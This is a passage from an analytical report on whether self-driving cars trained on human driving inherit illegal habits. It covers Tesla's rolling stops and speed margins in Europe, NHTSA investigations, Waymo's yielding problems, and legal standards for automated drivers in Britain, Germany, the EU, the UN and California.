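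An average can also hide differences in risk between groups. Waymo doesn't break down its pedestrian figure by age, race or disability, and seven crashes would be too few to compare groups. In published tests, detectors missed children far more often than adults. A fleet could injure many fewer people overall and still improve safety less for children than for adults.

### What lies behind a crash rate

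No one can tell from Waymo's low rate which part of its system is responsible. The company trains on human driving, corrects the policy with its Critic, checks each planned path against traffic rules, uses lidar as well as cameras, and chooses the areas it serves. Tesla's cars have no lidar, and they also differ from Waymo's in training, supervision and roads. If Tesla's robotaxis turn out to injure more pedestrians per mile, one or more of these differences could be the cause.

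The effects of cautious routing are especially hard to separate from those of skilled driving. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the areas where its cars drive, but a car that avoids the worst junctions within an area would lower its crash rate without handling pedestrians any better. Keeping to the speed limit could have a similar effect. A policy copied from impatient drivers might look safe because a rule outside the network limits its speed.

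A company could isolate a cause by running two versions of its software on the same streets with a single difference between them, but comparing their crash rates would be very slow. If one version injured pedestrians at Waymo's current rate and the other at twice that rate, each would need to drive about 900 million miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulation and records of near misses, which the companies already have, would produce an answer sooner.

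Crash rates also don't measure most of what pedestrians experience. A car that never yielded to people crossing could still have a low injury rate if they learned to wait for it to pass.

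## Disputes over speeding, rolling stops and failing to yield

A car can break traffic law for years without injuring anyone, so regulators and road-safety groups also examine whether it obeys speed limits, stops at stop signs and yields at crosswalks. When a car trained on human driving rolls through a stop sign, it may well have learned this from the recordings, because many drivers do the same. An engineer may also have programmed the behaviour, the owner may have chosen it in a menu, or the car may have misread the sign. These causes need different remedies. Removing a menu option, for example, would not change behaviour the network had learned.

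To show that the recordings caused the behavior, a developer could retrain the network without the clips of such driving and drive both versions through the same junctions. The evidence in the disputes below consists of recall filings, test drives, complaints and statements by companies and their former employees. None of it includes such a comparison, and in most cases it doesn't establish the cause.

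### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of customers software that could roll a car through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to switch it on in the settings. The car then had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

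Tesla's engineers wrote this behaviour, so the car did not learn it from human driving data. It had an on-off switch and a fixed list of conditions, which a habit copied from recordings would not have, and Tesla did not switch to end-to-end driving on city streets until 2024. The engineers may have designed it to make the car drive as people do.

Elon Musk defended the function on Twitter, writing that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions or injuries. This defence has some merit, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs only about 1.7 metres to stop from 5.6 mph. However, the condition about pedestrians protects only those the car has detected, and published detectors miss children more often than adults. A full stop gives the cameras more time to detect someone and clearly shows a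 person at the kerb that the car is waiting.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss FSD Beta's "rolling stop" function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. The dates suggest that the regulator's interest contributed to the decision, though Tesla calls the recall proactive on its support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*.

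Some people thought NHTSA was wrong to intervene. In the discussion under 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022), the blogger pointed out that many countries rarely use stop signs, relying instead on yield signs and roundabouts, and said they have better safety records than the United States. This is a reasonable argument for replacing some stop signs, but a weaker one for letting a car ignore those that remain, because a pedestrian at a stop sign expects the car to stop. Countries also differ in many other ways that could affect their safety records.

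Fortune (2023) reports that a year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its Full Self-Driving Beta software, under pressure from NHTSA. The faults included failing to come to a complete stop and not always following speed limits. Tesla had already promised to disable the programmed rolling stop, so these faults needed another explanation, but Fortune's description of the recall notice does not attribute them to training data.

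### Finding drivers who stop

The habits of recorded drivers became a direct concern once Tesla began training a network to plan the car's path. During a livestreamed drive in August 2023, Musk said that very few people stop completely at stop signs and that Tesla had to search for recordings of drivers who did. This is the clearest case of a company claiming that ordinary human driving would teach its cars to break the law. Tesla's fleet is large enough for it to know how often drivers stop completely, but Musk's remark is not a published count and does not show how the car would have driven without the extra recordings.

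The claim is consistent with how imitation learning works. Suppose 5 percent of recorded drivers stop fully and 95 percent roll through. A policy that always takes the most likely action would roll through every time. To make a full stop the most likely action, the developer would have to give each recording of a full stop more than 19 times the weight of each recording of a rolling stop, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. Adding recordings of more drivers who stop has the same effect and gives the network more varied examples.

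Tesla now also pays people to drive well. Its *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes a programme called Golden Manual, in which trained operators drive by hand to collect "high-quality" data for the end-to-end model. They have driven nearly two million miles in Europe. Tesla says its network imitates high-quality and safe human driving, but does not publish the operators' instructions or how much of the training uses their recordings.

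The same page describes a test on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. Each time the car reached a stop sign, crosswalk or other listed feature, Tesla counted a failure if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the drive safe or lawful.

| Feature | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
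| School zone | 652 | 3 | 1 in 217 |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 1 in 295 |

Stop signs had one of the worst results among the 24 features, although Tesla reports no safety-critical events at stop signs. The car may have missed some signs, rolled past others or stopped in the wrong place. Tesla does not separate these failures, so blaming leftover habits from ordinary drivers would be a guess. The crosswalk figure is also limited evidence that the car yields to pedestrians, because Tesla counts crosswalks whether or not anyone is waiting at them.

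Failing to stop can be fatal even when a person is supervising. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Tesla's data confirms that one of its driver-assistance systems was on, but that does not explain why the car ran the sign or why the driver did not stop it.

### The Dutch approval and the 50 percent margin

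European regulators normally approve a driver-assistance system before customers can use it. A manufacturer whose technology does not fit the existing rules can ask for an exemption if it shows at least equivalent safety. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) a provisional approval of this kind on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. Other EU countries could then recognise the Dutch decision or wait for an EU-wide vote.

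The approved system could deliberately exceed a speed limit in two ways. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport regulator, explains that drivers could set a margin of up to 50 percent above the limit the car had detected, though the car still adapted to the situation and would not always drive that fast. A contextual speed setting also let the car follow other traffic when the detected limit seemed uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla had asked for an exemption to permit this even above the detected limit.

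When a car speeds because the driver set a margin over the limit, that does not show that the network learned to speed. The contextual setting is harder to classify. Tesla presents it as a correction for misread limits, but it makes the car base its speed on surrounding traffic, so the car can copy other drivers' speeding without having learned it from recordings.

Tesla gave the regulators two reasons for the margin, according to Traficom. If the car misreads a limit as lower than it is, the driver needs a way to stop it from driving too slowly. And where other drivers exceed the limit, a car that keeps strictly to it could disrupt traffic. Traficom accepted that the margin gives drivers flexibility but noted that it also permits deliberate speeding. It warned that speeding is very common in Finland and so might be very common with this system too. Its overall view of the system was still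 positive, and it reported that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

The Finnish limits on the margin were looser where pedestrians needed more protection. The system could not exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h on motorways, which pedestrians cannot use, but the 50 percent margin applied on other roads, including city streets.

RDW defended its work in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had run more than 1,000 tests of its own over more than 3,000 hours, checked how Tesla collected its data, and reviewed Tesla's statistics. It also required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. Since the approval, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The document does not define "relevant incidents" or discuss the speed margin. RDW's tests are evidence against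 the charge that it simply accepted Tesla's word, but they do not address the objection to speeding.

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, recognised the approval after a shortened test period. In The Brussels Times' *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads* (2026), the region's mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, credited the system with a "defensive driving style". The OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026) describes internal warnings about safety and limited local testing, as well as traffic violations and an accident. That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of what happened in the tests.

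### The tests in Belgium

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla for three days and about 400 kilometres with its supervised self-driving system on. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches that the group tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. The general limit in the city is 30 km/h, and only certain major roads have a limit of 50 or 70 km/h, according to Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*.

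The car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is not allowed. Johanna.be found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians, and it often yielded before it had to, but the group did not think this made up for the speeding. One kind of behaviour is not enough to judge pedestrian safety, because a car that stops for everyone it sees at a crosswalk can still be going too fast to stop for someone it sees late.

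Several causes could produce an average of 44 km/h. With the maximum margin, a car in a 30 km/h zone could drive at up to 45 km/h. But the screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h even after the car had recognised a 30 km/h sign, and a car using a 50 km/h limit would also drive at about 44 km/h in city traffic. The display makes a misapplied limit the more likely explanation. A network that had learned from drivers who ignore 30 km/h zones could also drive this way, but that is only a guess. To separate the causes, testers could set the margin to zero, turn off the contextual speed setting, check that the car has the right limit, and drive on an empty street. If the car still went too fast, its learned behaviour would be a much more likely cause.

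A 100-day trial in Australia also points to trouble with signs. The people supervising a Tesla had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). In one case, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after it had ended. It had recognised the limit but not the hours. The car was probably not copying human drivers, since few of them would slow down for a school zone at night.

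The Flemish transport ministry replied to Johanna.be that the system learns and adapts over time, and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". Drivers are fully responsible when using driver assistance, but a screen that shows 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone makes that responsibility harder to meet because it gives them a false reason not to brake.

Settings seem to matter in the United States too, where a menu option may add to whatever speeding the network has learned. One former employee told Reuters that Tesla's workers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph after the company introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, according to Carrier Management (2026). Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25-mph zone. Reuters did not see the clips, and workers review only the footage their managers assign to them, so these accounts can't show how common such speeding is.

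### Tesla's answer on speed

Reuters reports that Tesla released a study in September 2026 that found its cars matched the speed of surrounding traffic, and the *Article 39* page includes a study with that conclusion. Tesla took 708 random samples of driving by its European engineering fleet and compared the car's speed with the speeds of nearby vehicles going the same way. After it excluded slow traffic, 680 samples remained. The car exceeded the median speed of the vehicles around it in 12 of these, or about 2 percent. Tesla concludes that the contextual setting corrects wrong speed limits without causing excessive speeding.

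Tesla chose only samples in which the software had already raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was nearby. The study therefore cannot measure how often the car speeds or how it behaves on an empty road. It also does not compare the car's speed with the posted limit, so if traffic in a 30 km/h zone is moving at 50 km/h, a Tesla that also drives at 50 km/h counts as a success.

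The result also follows partly from the method of comparison. A car that follows another vehicle in the same lane cannot drive faster than it for long without hitting it. When only one other vehicle is nearby, its speed is both the median and the maximum. Nearly all drivers, including reckless ones stuck in a queue, would rarely outpace the traffic they are following.

Tesla could answer the objection with data it already has. For every kilometre driven on roads with a 30 km/h limit, it could publish the car's speed, the limit the car detected and the driver's chosen margin. EVwire notes that the study addresses speeding, which France gave as a reason to oppose the system. The study shows that the cars keep pace with surrounding traffic, but it doesn't show that this pace is safe.

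### The cut to 10 percent

Other governments wanted the margin removed or reduced. In June 2026, Sweden asked for Tesla to remove the option to set speeds above the limit, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026). On 6 October, the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a deal with Tesla to limit the excess to 10 percent and promised to support rapid approval across Europe.

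RDW approved the change on 3 November. On its news page, RDW confirms that it approved changes to the system and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. According to RDW's announcement, as quoted by the French trade site Tesla Mag (2026), the margin falls from 50 to at most 10 percent. The margin also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW has not specified which functions.

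The new margin makes a large difference in a 30 km/h zone if the car correctly identifies the zone. The table uses the same reaction time and braking as before.

| Speed in a 30 km/h zone | Stopping distance | If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, the limit | 9.1 m | Stops 2.9 m short |
| 33 km/h, with the 10% margin | 10.6 m | Stops 1.4 m short |
| 45 km/h, with the old 50% margin | 17.4 m | Hits her at 31 km/h |
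| 55 km/h, with the 10% margin on a misread limit of 50 | 24.3 m | Hits her at 47 km/h |

Cutting the margin does not remove the danger in the last row. The car adds a percentage to the speed limit it detects, and Johanna.be found that the detected limit was often wrong. Even with the margin reset to zero, the car in that row would drive at 50 km/h, which is still far too fast for the street. Correcting the detected limit may therefore matter more for pedestrians in these zones than reducing the margin further.

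The EU-wide vote has not yet taken place. Governments had expected it in October, but UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, citing Electrek, puts it no earlier than December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Nine states besides the Netherlands had recognised the Dutch approval by early November, and Italy had joined Germany in calling for a quick decision. On 16 November, RDW approved further changes to how the system warns inattentive drivers.

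The vote could eventually turn one company's exemption on matching traffic into a general rule for all manufacturers. Traficom explains that if the European Commission authorises the exemption, the Commission must then adapt the general rules, which takes about two years. After that, any manufacturer can use the technology.

### Red lights and wrong lanes in the United States

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of nearly 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with Full Self-Driving on. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles.

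By 3 December, the count in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that Tesla had to file, and four media reports. Some of these 80 reports could describe the same event. Tesla asked for more time to answer the agency's questions and, according to NHTSA (2026), still had 8,313 records to review by hand in January. Those records came from a keyword search, and many had nothing to do with traffic violations.

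Carrier Management listed the investigation as still active in late May 2026. It was still a preliminary evaluation in the latest official documents. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, the more advanced stage.

Tesla generally argues that the driver must supervise the car and remains responsible. NHTSA accepts that description, so it focuses on whether the car's manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a driver to prevent them. It has asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting at least 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must include what the car detected, whether this was accurate or conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what information it gave the driver.

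Those timelines could narrow down the cause. If the car classified a red light as green, the fault lies in its perception. If it recognised the red light and planned to drive on, the fault lies in its decision, and the training data may be the cause. At least some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before moving off. Causal confusion is one possible explanation, though nobody has shown that it happened here. A policy might learn to set off when the cars beside it do, because adjacent lanes in the recordings usually get a green light at the same time. At a junction where the next lane has its own green arrow, that policy would drive into traffic.

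Several of the incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. Because the fault recurred in one place, it seems more likely to come from the junction's layout, signals or map than from a general habit learned from drivers. Few people stop at a red light and then drive through it, so if the recordings contributed, the system probably learned a misleading correlation from them rather than copying bad driving.

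### Failing to yield

Johanna.be praised how a Tesla yielded to pedestrians in a 400-kilometre test, while three former Tesla employees told Reuters that a group known informally as the "trauma team" reviewed near misses of pedestrians. Two people said they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the car had not recognised someone in a crosswalk. Two others remembered cars that nearly hit children. These accounts can all be true, because the team's job was to review failures, and 400 kilometres is too short a test to encounter many rare ones. If the employees are right that the cars failed to recognise people, the cause was poor detection rather than a habit of refusing to yield copied from human drivers.

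Waymo has also faced complaints about yielding. At the end of 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that its robotaxis had repeatedly failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo has said that its cars learn social norms as well as traffic law, which comes close to attributing the behaviour to human drivers, since local drivers often don't stop for someone at the kerb either. But this is a general statement about training and doesn't establish why the cars failed to stop for Fowler.

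Waymo has also deliberately made its cars more assertive, telling the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that cars that were too passive held up traffic. This change comes from a decision about the objective, regardless of what the recordings contain. For example, if Waymo's Critic gives more weight to progress, a car could become less likely to wait at a crosswalk. An assertive car may be easier for other drivers to predict, but a car that keeps moving gives pedestrians a reason to stay on the kerb.

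School buses are a clearer case, because American drivers generally have to stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year and reported that they continued after a software update. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct their software, and Engadget later reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the problem continued. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, but there is no public evidence that Waymo's cars learned it from them.

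Tesla has had similar trouble. Five former employees told Reuters that dedicated teams worked on the system's problems with recognising school buses. Both companies made targeted corrections, which is sensible for a rule that is easy to state. Failures to yield at ordinary crosswalks are harder to correct this way, because the car has to judge whether a pedestrian wants to cross.

### Whether matching traffic is safer

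The argument for matching the speed of traffic has some merit, because differences in speed do cause crashes. A car driving well below the speed of surrounding traffic forces others to brake or overtake, and an impatient driver may overtake where someone is crossing. The best-known evidence for the argument comes from David Solomon, a US government researcher. In 1964, he reported that vehicles travelling near the average speed on main rural highways had the lowest crash rates, while both slower and faster vehicles had higher rates.

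Later researchers questioned the result for slow vehicles, since some of those vehicles were slowing to turn. Even if the result holds, it comes from rural highways, where few people walk. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether a car can stop in time and how fast it is going if it can't, not on whether it matches the speed of other cars.

The evidence on that point is much stronger. Brian Tefft estimated in a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 percent at an impact speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), 25 percent at 32 mph (51 km/h) and 50 percent at 42 mph (68 km/h). In the table above, the car travelling at 30 km/h does not hit the pedestrian. The car travelling at 55 km/h hits her at 47 km/h, which puts her risk of death between 10 and 25 percent.

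The risk from driving slower than other traffic is smaller. Suppose a Tesla is keeping to 30 km/h and a similar car hits it from behind at 50 km/h. The collision changes each car's speed by about 10 km/h, and seat belts, headrests and a metal body protect the occupants. Such collisions could be much more frequent than pedestrian crashes, but they are also easier to prevent, because the driver behind can see the slower car from a distance.

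Matching the speed of traffic also preserves speeding. If traffic in a 30 km/h zone moves at 44 km/h and each new automated car matches it, the average stays at 44 no matter how many join. By contrast, a car that keeps to the limit on a single-lane street makes everyone behind it slow down, which protects people from those cars too. The drivers behind share the delay with its passengers, and some will resent it.

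The case for matching the speed of surrounding traffic is strongest where the car has misread the limit. On a motorway, a car that wrongly slows to 50 km/h among vehicles doing 120 endangers everyone in it and behind it, so matching traffic is a reasonable safeguard there. In a 30 km/h zone, fast traffic is much weaker evidence of a misread sign, because drivers often exceed such limits. A regulator could allow cars to match traffic above the detected limit only on roads closed to pedestrians. Elsewhere, a car that is unsure of the limit could use the lowest plausible one, and the driver could press the accelerator if that was too low.

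## What the law requires of an automated driver

A legislator can require an automated car to obey traffic law, to drive as well as a good human driver, or to keep injuries below a measured level. A driving policy trained on ordinary drivers may meet one requirement and fail another. If it drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone because the recorded drivers did, it breaks the law. But it could still injure fewer people than they do if it reacts faster.

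### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on British roads only after the Secretary of State for Transport has authorised it. The minister applies the self-driving test described in Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The maker must intend a feature of the car to let it travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally.

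The Act requires a Statement of Safety Principles to define "safely". Under its two aims, authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads must be safer with the cars than without them. The statement is still a draft, which the government published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

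British courts already judge human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. A driver who falls below it commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, also considered holding automated cars to the standard of a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, or to that of the average driver. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard for automated cars, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

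Some critics consider the "careful and competent" standard too low for a machine that doesn't get tired. The Department for Transport replies that the average driver includes people who are drunk or distracted, so the standard is already above average, and that nobody has defined a higher one. It also fears that a higher standard would delay cars that could prevent injuries. The reply is reasonable, but participants in the department's own public workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

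The draft spells out the requirement in ten principles, mostly about behaviour. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it. The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as they are.

That assumption holds better for frequent failures than for rare ones. In Tesla's European tests, safety drivers had to intervene at one stop sign in 14 and one crosswalk in 295. At those rates, the software would have less than a 3 percent chance of passing 50 stop signs without a failure, but about an 84 percent chance of passing 50 crosswalks without one. An examiner who watched 50 of each would almost certainly notice the problem with stop signs but probably miss the one with crosswalks.

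A policy that copied ordinary drivers would have difficulty meeting the first principle, which covers traffic law, speed limits and the Highway Code. Since 2022 the Code has advised drivers to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing, although the law requires them to give way only to people already on it. The principle therefore protects people waiting at the kerb, to whom Oregon law did not require drivers to give way in the Portland experiments.

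Two other principles concern pedestrians directly. The first is that cars should be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. The second is that they should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department gives cyclists and pedestrians as examples of groups, but the wording could also cover children, whom detectors miss more often than adults. The draft does not define "disproportionate", so a company could not tell from it how large a difference in yielding between groups would breach the second principle.

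### The same driver in the UN rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules come in two versions: a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation for countries with other systems, including the United States.

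The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

The general standard quoted in the British consultation is safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The car must also comply with traffic laws, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the March draft of the Global Technical Regulation, under which the car must not cause a collision and must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

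According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), assessors will rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. They will rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Manufacturers also help define what "competent and careful" means. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may compare the car with a reference driver, as Waymo does with its ReD model, or with a list of good behaviours, and neither approach is presumed to be better. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it lets a company propose the standard for its own product, so an assessor needs enough expertise to reject a standard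 that is too lenient.

The Dutch authority RDW has considered a stricter standard for automated lane keeping. According to the Department for Transport, the standard would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Few of the drivers recorded by a customer fleet would meet that standard.

### Whose safety comes first

German law on automated driving began with 20 ethical guidelines, issued in 2017 by a commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) describes them as non-binding. According to iMOVE's summary, protecting human life has top priority in dangerous situations, ahead of property. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It must also always be clear whether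 the human or the computer is driving.

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to set requirements for driverless vehicles. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move these vehicles from trials to regular operation. Section 1e of the Act now requires such a vehicle to be able to follow traffic rules by itself. Its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

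The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a similar ban for fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. It also forbids the car to put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside, though it does not require the car to minimise deaths. Manufacturers therefore cannot sell the cars that participants in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues preferred to buy, which protect passengers at pedestrians' expense.

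Under the rule, a planner's cost function would weight harm to a pedestrian at least as heavily as equal harm to a passenger. The rule would not determine how much travel time to give up to prevent either harm. The regulation also requires the car to give human life the highest priority, but a planner could hardly apply this as a strict ranking. The definition of unreasonable risk provides a more workable limit, which is the risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and, where available, data from "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles".

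The most useful provision for pedestrians, though less prominent, requires the car to anticipate danger from vulnerable road users, including those hidden from view, and to drive in a way that minimises the risk. A policy that passes the hidden crosswalk at 50 km/h because human drivers do would have trouble meeting this requirement, even if nobody stepped out during the test.

The ban on weighing personal characteristics applies only when a risk to human life is unavoidable, so it does not address problems in everyday driving, such as a car that makes Black pedestrians wait longer at a crosswalk. The ban is also hard to reconcile with another clause, under which the car should take people's vulnerability into account in an emergency. Children are more vulnerable than adults, but age is a personal characteristic. A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by making the car slow down earlier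 around children, long before it has to choose between two victims.

### Enforcing traffic rules in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which deal mainly with equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has studied how 81 of these standards could apply to automated designs, but no federal agency examines how a driverless car drives before it goes on sale. NHTSA's main power over driving behaviour is to investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did when Tesla's software let cars roll through stop signs.

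The UN rules could change this. NHTSA asked in its January 2026 *Notice and Request for Comment* whether the draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it would affect innovation. A country that belongs to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating a new global regulation into its own law, but it can decline if it explains why in writing.

States write the traffic rules, and California closed a gap in enforcing them on 1 July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a rule can now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving endangered someone. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

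The department then investigates and decides what the company has to fix, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The memo mentions no fine. A required correction is more useful than a fine for changing a learned habit, because one software change can alter the behaviour of every car in the fleet. But officers record only the violations they see, and a pedestrian who waits at the kerb while cars pass may have no violation to report.

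| | Traffic rules | Good human driver | Measured safety level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, with the Highway Code | Careful and competent, as a minimum | Roads must become safer, but no number | Act passed, principles in draft |
| Germany, section 1e | Yes | No | No | In force |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Yes | Data on careful driving inform the criteria | No more risk than comparable manual driving | In force |
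| UN Regulation | Yes | Competent and careful | No number | Awaiting adoption |
| California's notices | Yes | No | No | In force |

### When the safe manoeuvre breaks a rule

Every standard in the table includes traffic rules, and those rules sometimes prevent a car from leaving enough room when it passes someone. Suppose a cyclist rides in a lane three metres wide, and her outer side is 1.1 metres from the kerb. A car 1.8 metres wide that stays in the lane leaves her at most 10 centimetres. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the centre line by 1.4 metres. If the line is solid, the car can pass dangerously close, cross the line unlawfully or wait behind her.

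The British Highway Code resolves part of this conflict by allowing a driver to cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less if the road ahead is clear. A car could therefore pass a cyclist riding at 15 km/h but would have to stay behind one riding at 20 km/h. German rules require 1.5 metres of clearance in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, with no such exception for crossing the line, so a car that cannot leave that much room without crossing has to wait.

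When a car cannot continue without breaking a rule, for instance because a broken-down van blocks its lane, German law has the car put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping. The car can propose a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This keeps the decision with an identifiable person, but it could leave the car standing in traffic until the supervisor responds.

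A European Commission expert group chaired by Bonnefon took a more flexible view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It treated traffic rules as a means to safety, not an end in themselves. It recommended that policymakers work out when to change a rule, when to let the car depart from it, and when to leave the decision to a human. The group said a car should be able to explain any departure from a rule. It also wanted cars to adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the reverse.

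NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, likewise acknowledges that human drivers sometimes cross double lines to get safely past a broken-down vehicle, and says automated cars should be able to handle such situations. The binding 2022 EU regulation requires the car to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and contains no comparable passage.

A written exception like Britain's has a practical advantage over relying on what the network has learned, because an examiner can test whether the car follows it. Recordings show that drivers cross solid lines, but not whether they crossed to protect a cyclist or to save time. A network trained on both kinds of crossing could learn to cross for either reason.

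The EU regulation creates a similar conflict over speed, because it requires cars to drive at safe speeds and also to avoid disrupting traffic. Where most drivers speed, a manufacturer could cite the second requirement to justify matching them, much as Tesla did when it sought Dutch approval for its driver-assistance system. But the regulation requires the car to adapt to traffic in a "safety oriented way", which gives little support for speeding near pedestrians.

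### Who answers for a learned habit

With driver assistance, the supervising driver remains responsible, but the rules for these systems published on EUR-Lex also require the manufacturer to design the system to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre it initiates. When the driver initiates the manoeuvre, the system only assists. If a car rolls through a stop sign in a manoeuvre the system initiated, the manufacturer's design may therefore be at fault, even if the police penalise the driver.

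Human supervision is a weak safeguard when the car has a habit the driver doesn't expect. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², has to start braking about 17 metres before the stop line. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 13 metres, so he has about half a second to notice that the car hasn't braked. If he has seen it stop correctly a hundred times, he will probably notice too late. It is reasonable to hold him responsible for watching the road, but much less reasonable to hold him responsible for the car's habit.

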